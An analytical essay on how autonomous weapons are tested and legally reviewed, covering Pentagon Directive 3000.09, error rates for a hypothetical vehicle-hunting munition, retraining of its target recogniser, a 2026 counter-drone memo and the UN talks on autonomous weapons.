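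| Senior review | Signed approvals | Three officials, twice |

The only numbers in the directive are the counts of officials. It is reasonable to leave out error rates because the policy covers both naval guns that shoot at missiles far from land and munitions that search farmland for vehicles to attack, and a tolerable error rate depends on how many protected people and objects each weapon will encounter. But somebody still has to choose a rate for each weapon. A programme manager facing a deadline might call 300 passes without a false target "sufficient", although they would show only that the false target rate is below about 1 per cent, which is ten times the munition's limit for tractors.

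The directive makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing the "establishment of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, and "concrete, testable requirements" for every part of a weapon except its AI. For the AI, the under secretary and the Pentagon's chief AI officer must write testable requirements for the department's ethical principles and its strategy for responsible AI. The AI officer also issues guidance on testing. The requirements for the target recogniser, the part most likely to mistake a bus for a tank, therefore start from principles such as "reliable" and "governable".

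Two definitions in the glossary affect what testers would count. Minimising failure means reducing "unintended engagements" to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission. It explicitly does not mean never attacking, so a tester has to measure missed targets as well as false ones. An unintended engagement is one against people or objects that commanders did not intend to attack, or one that causes unacceptable collateral damage. Whether an engagement is unintended therefore depends on the commander's intention, while distinction depends on what is there. If an outdated file led planners to target the school in Minab, as former officials believe, the missile arguably hit what they intended, but the school would count as a false target under a discrimination requirement.

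The requirement concerning adaptive adversaries is the hardest to meet. Suppose the test team drapes nets over its tanks and the detection rate falls from 95 to 70 per cent. The supplier can recover some of the loss by lowering the decision threshold, but the munition will then also attack more tractors. Testers have to measure the rates of detection and mistaken attack again after every such adjustment, and a real enemy may still use a countermeasure the test team did not think of. The phrase "realistic and practicable" limits the countermeasures that testers must consider, but someone still has to guess which ones an enemy will find practicable.

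### Policy in 2025 and 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum that, according to the legal news service Mondaq, ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. The memorandum also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop standard methods for testing AI. Those deadlines fell on 3 September and 3 October.

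The 2023 text appears to be the latest version of the directive published as of early December. The Pentagon may have revised it since, because the law requires the Pentagon to notify congressional committees of a revision but not to publish it. Nobody outside government can therefore say whether the Pentagon has removed the phrase "sufficient confidence" or replaced it with something more exact.

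Outside writers proposed changes while the revision was pending. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, called for updating the definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system. The directive currently covers only weapon systems. If Maven's recogniser falls outside it, software that proposes targets to thousands of users would be exempt from tests that a single munition has to pass.

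The Pentagon changed its targeting doctrine, the official procedure for choosing what to attack. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, says officials approved the new version in April without announcing it. A chapter on the future describes a shift from systems in which a person starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output and includes new material on reducing civilian harm. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

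The chapter describes a possible future and does not override the directive. Still, if the Pentagon moves towards monitoring, more will depend on whether people can catch a wrong label in time, which the Patriot crews could not do. Targeting specialists described to Bloomberg one use of automation that might help, which is to check a target file against public maps so that a person looks again at anything odd. The map has to come from a different source than the file, or both may contain the same error.

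There are now fewer people to check the evidence. In a May 2025 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office (DOT&E) to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. Under the directive, that office sets standards for realistic tests, judges whether the major weapons it oversees have met them, and decides what happens after those weapons are changed. An office that small can still read test reports, but it has less capacity to question how a supplier chose the tractors used in its tests.

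Some evidence also suggests that follow-up is weak. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. The office surveyed ten officials, each building a different military AI system. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, and four said that their systems' requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. The team that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten posts by February. The survey does not prove any breach of the directive, because some of the ten projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons. But officials must verify that a monitoring regime is in place before fielding an autonomous weapon that needs senior review.

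Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports deadlines of 7 January 2027 for giving the president a choice of commander and 1 October for a first operating capability. The organisers planned to discuss the command's purchasing powers with Congress by the end of December, and wrote that the secretary could delegate his existing powers if Congress did not legislate. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes support for the command in the 2027 defence bill as doubtful.

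In an October letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the organisers wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems the military buys in quantity. Frequent trials with real units would probably reveal the kinds of faults that Patriot's developers discovered late. To test distinction, though, the organisers would have to put buses and ambulances on the course and count attacks on them as well as hits on targets. Combat gives worse data than trials, because often nobody can visit the wreck to see what it was.

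### What a legal reviewer asks

A legal weapons review is a state's assessment of whether it can lawfully use a new weapon. Article 36 of the Protocol requires parties to conduct one when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a weapon, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not bind the United States, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews as a matter of policy. If a weapon needs senior approval, lawyers must complete a preliminary review before formal development and a full review before fielding.

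The reviewer first asks whether a treaty bans this kind of weapon, as one bans blinding lasers, and whether the weapon would by its nature cause unnecessary suffering. The munition's ordinary warhead makes these questions easy. The difficult question is whether its users can direct it at a specific military objective. A lawyer reviewing a rifle can leave most of that to the soldier who aims it, but the munition selects the vehicle it strikes, so the lawyer has to assess how well its recogniser works.

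To answer, the lawyer needs detailed test results, not just a certificate that the munition passed. The file should contain the false target and detection rates for each class and condition, with the number of trials for each rate. It should also describe where the munition failed, what the test team did to fool it, and the model version and threshold the team used. The lawyer also needs to know the planned tactics, because they affect how many protected vehicles the munitions will encounter.

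Even with a perfect file, the lawyer has no legal error limit to compare it with, as Hughes found. And if Wood is right that distinction restricts attacks rather than weapons, almost any recogniser would be lawful somewhere, such as a desert with no civilians, so a finding that a weapon is "lawful" would give little information. The useful product of the review is a set of conditions for using the weapon: the vehicle types, the terrain, the season, and a maximum number of expected encounters with protected vehicles. Commanders would still have to judge each operation, but they would know what the lawyer had assumed.

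Britain, which is bound by Article 36, published an account of how it reviews weapons in 2016. Military lawyers at the defence ministry's doctrine centre advise at several stages of a purchase, so they can object before the design is fixed. They ask much the same questions as their American counterparts, and also consider how the law may develop. Britain's AI directive, JSP 936, makes named senior officers responsible, but Britain has no close equivalent to the American panels of three officials. Neither country's published rules set an error rate above which a lawyer should reject a weapon.

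### When an updated model becomes a new weapon

Article 36 does not define "new". The ICRC's 2006 guide to these reviews counts a weapon as new if its owner modifies it after it has passed a review. Taken literally, that would require another legal review every time a recogniser is retrained. Directive 3000.09 also requires legal review of a "modification", but does not specify how large a change must be to count as one.

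The directive is more specific about senior approval. A modified weapon needs a new review if it falls outside the earlier approval because its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those that officials approved. The table applies this rule to the munition.

| Change | New senior review? | New test evidence |
|---|---|---|
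| Engineers correct a fault in the clock software | Probably not | Tests of the corrected code and of aborts |
| Engineers raise the attack threshold | Probably not | Detection rate |
| Engineers retrain the recogniser on a new tractor | Only if the algorithm now differs "substantially" | All rates, in every condition |
| The army adds troop carriers to the target list | Yes | All rates, above all for ambulances with the same hull |
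| The army uses the unchanged munition over a town | Unclear | Rates among town traffic |
| The enemy starts using a new kind of decoy | Unclear | Rates with the decoy present |

The last two are unclear because the rule refers to modified versions, and nobody has modified anything. Other parts of the directive partly fill this gap. Commanders must use a weapon in a manner consistent with its testing, and its owner must watch for changes in the surroundings that call for more tests. Harvest could therefore make the munition's test evidence out of date even if the software stays the same.

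Retraining the recogniser is the most common change and the hardest to classify under the directive. After any change, engineers must do "appropriate" tests to show that safety features have not got worse. The directive adds specific rules for a new "operating state", defined as a variable reflecting the status of the system. The Congressional Research Service reads this as covering changes due to machine learning. But if the munition's states are searching, diving and breaking off, retraining adds no new state and instead changes which vehicles cause the munition to go from searching to diving. On that narrower reading, only the general duty to do "appropriate" tests applies, and a programme could try to satisfy it by replaying old recordings.

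### Continuous review or a full repeat

Delay can also kill people, which is the best argument for approving updates quickly. Suppose a new harvester appears and the munition labels 5 per cent of them as tanks. Engineers retrain the model in a week and reduce the rate to 0.1 per cent. If the army repeats every flight in the original plan, which would take about 300 days for tractors alone, it will keep using the worse model until the flights are finished. In 1,000 encounters with these harvesters, the old model would be expected to select 50 as targets and the new model 1. The army could instead keep the munition away from districts with harvesters, but in a war it may not want to. Camouflage also changes faster than a year-long review. The directive requires that engineers be able to reprogram a weapon quickly.

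However, retraining on harvesters may have made the model worse at recognising ambulances. Small increases in error can also accumulate over a series of updates. Suppose officials approve each monthly update if its error rate is no more than 10 per cent higher than that of the previous version. A bus error rate of 0.05 per cent could then grow within a year to 0.05 × 1.1¹², or about 0.16 per cent, which is three times the limit. Trials would not reveal the individual increases, because testers would need more than a million encounters with buses to reliably detect a rise from 0.05 to 0.055 per cent. Officials should therefore judge each update against the original limits, not against the previous version.

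Separating the lawyer's reasoning from the tester's evidence narrows the dispute. If the target list, the ground and the tactics stay the same, most of the legal reasoning holds for the retrained model, and a lawyer could confirm it in days, but the test count restarts at zero. Before any retraining, a lawyer could approve the limits, the retesting plan and a list of changes that would reopen the whole review. Testers would then screen each new model on unseen recordings and run a fresh sample of test flights before accepting it.

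This plan still needs the flights. An army in a hurry can legitimately reduce their number by approving the retrained munition for fewer conditions. If it approved only two of the 20, such as midday and dusk over bare soil, the number of tractor passes would fall to 5,990, or about 30 days of flights. It could add other conditions as results came in.

Continuous review also depends on records, because a lawyer cannot assess a change that was not recorded. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September requires software teams that use AI to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. It also requires a person to approve AI-made changes to safety-critical functions. These rules concern AI that writes code, but the same kind of record for a recogniser's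 weights and training images would show a reviewer what had changed, though not how the change affected the recogniser's behaviour.

### The counter-drone memorandum

A Pentagon order on counter-drone weapons shows how reviews can be made faster. Hegseth signed it on 28 September 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. According to the official summary in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the order forbids the services from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk". Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Officials must also use approvals and test data from other parts of the government, and give interim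 or conditional approval where tests indicate low or manageable risk.

Much of this is sensible. If the Navy has shown that a jammer does not set off ammunition stored nearby, the Army learns little by showing it again. A base that waits months for permission may be attacked in the meantime, and the order rightly requires officials to weigh that risk.

The rule on repeat reviews works less well for a learned recogniser. Engineers usually know whether a new battery or a stronger transmitter creates a new risk because they understand what the part does, but they have to test new weights to find out. If a service must show a new risk before it can repeat the review, it may need the results of the repeat review to show that risk. The order would be safer if "configuration" explicitly included the model's weights and threshold, so that every retrained model counted as a different configuration.

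The term "use" needs the same care, because the number of false alarms depends on where the system operates. Suppose a recogniser labels 1 per cent of harmless flying objects as hostile drones. At a desert base that sees ten such objects a week, it would raise a false alarm about once in ten weeks. Near a city with 1,000 hobby drones, delivery drones and light aircraft a week, it would raise ten a week, even if the error rate stayed at 1 per cent. A commander near the city could not rely on the desert base's approval, because the test behind it would not reflect conditions near the city.

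The 10-day period starts only once the lawyers have the necessary information, so the target does not shorten the trials. Its effect depends on whether a lawyer can insist that the necessary information includes error rates for each class of harmless object.

The order's incentives favour approval, however. An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to the counter-drone task force, and if an official does not answer within 30 days, the requester must tell the secretary's office. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a corrected version dated 5 November, under which officials are to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Completed legal reviews also go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. The published summaries mention no matching record for approvals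 that later prove to be mistakes, so an official who approves a recogniser may never have to explain why.

The order covers only counter-drone systems, many of which jam drones rather than shoot at them, and it does not change the rules on when troops may use these systems. It should affect people on the ground less than the munition does. If the Pentagon extended the same rules to weapons that attack vehicles, the gap concerning retrained models would matter far more.

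### Testing in the UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries. Under the guiding principles they adopted in 2019, risk assessment and mitigation should be part of designing, developing, testing and deploying such weapons. In 2023 their expert group added that states should, where necessary, limit a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its use. The munition's specification contains these same limits. The UN texts, like Directive 3000.09, contain no numbers, and they include much less about evidence than the directive, which requires tests against adaptive adversaries and new tests after changes.

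The treaty's review conference in November 2026 was meant to decide the next step. The experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it would be binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). The chair proposed two years of negotiation on a binding protocol. The United States wanted five more years of work towards a non-binding text, according to press reports collected in Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028. The U.S. Wanted Slower Talks*.

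The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that countries will spend two years developing an instrument and that the experts will recommend whether it should be binding. According to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate", and the United States and Russia oppose a binding agreement. Because the group works by consensus, either country could still block such an agreement.

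The ICRC regretted the result. It wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restricts the rest. The munition attacks vehicles, so whether such a treaty would ban it depends partly on how negotiators define "unpredictable", and they would need a definition that can be tested. They might call a weapon predictable if its measured error rates hold throughout a stated range of operating conditions. The munition could meet that definition over bare fields in spring and fail it in the same district at harvest. A ban on the weapon itself would have to treat both cases alike, while a restriction on use could permit the munition in spring and forbid it at harvest.
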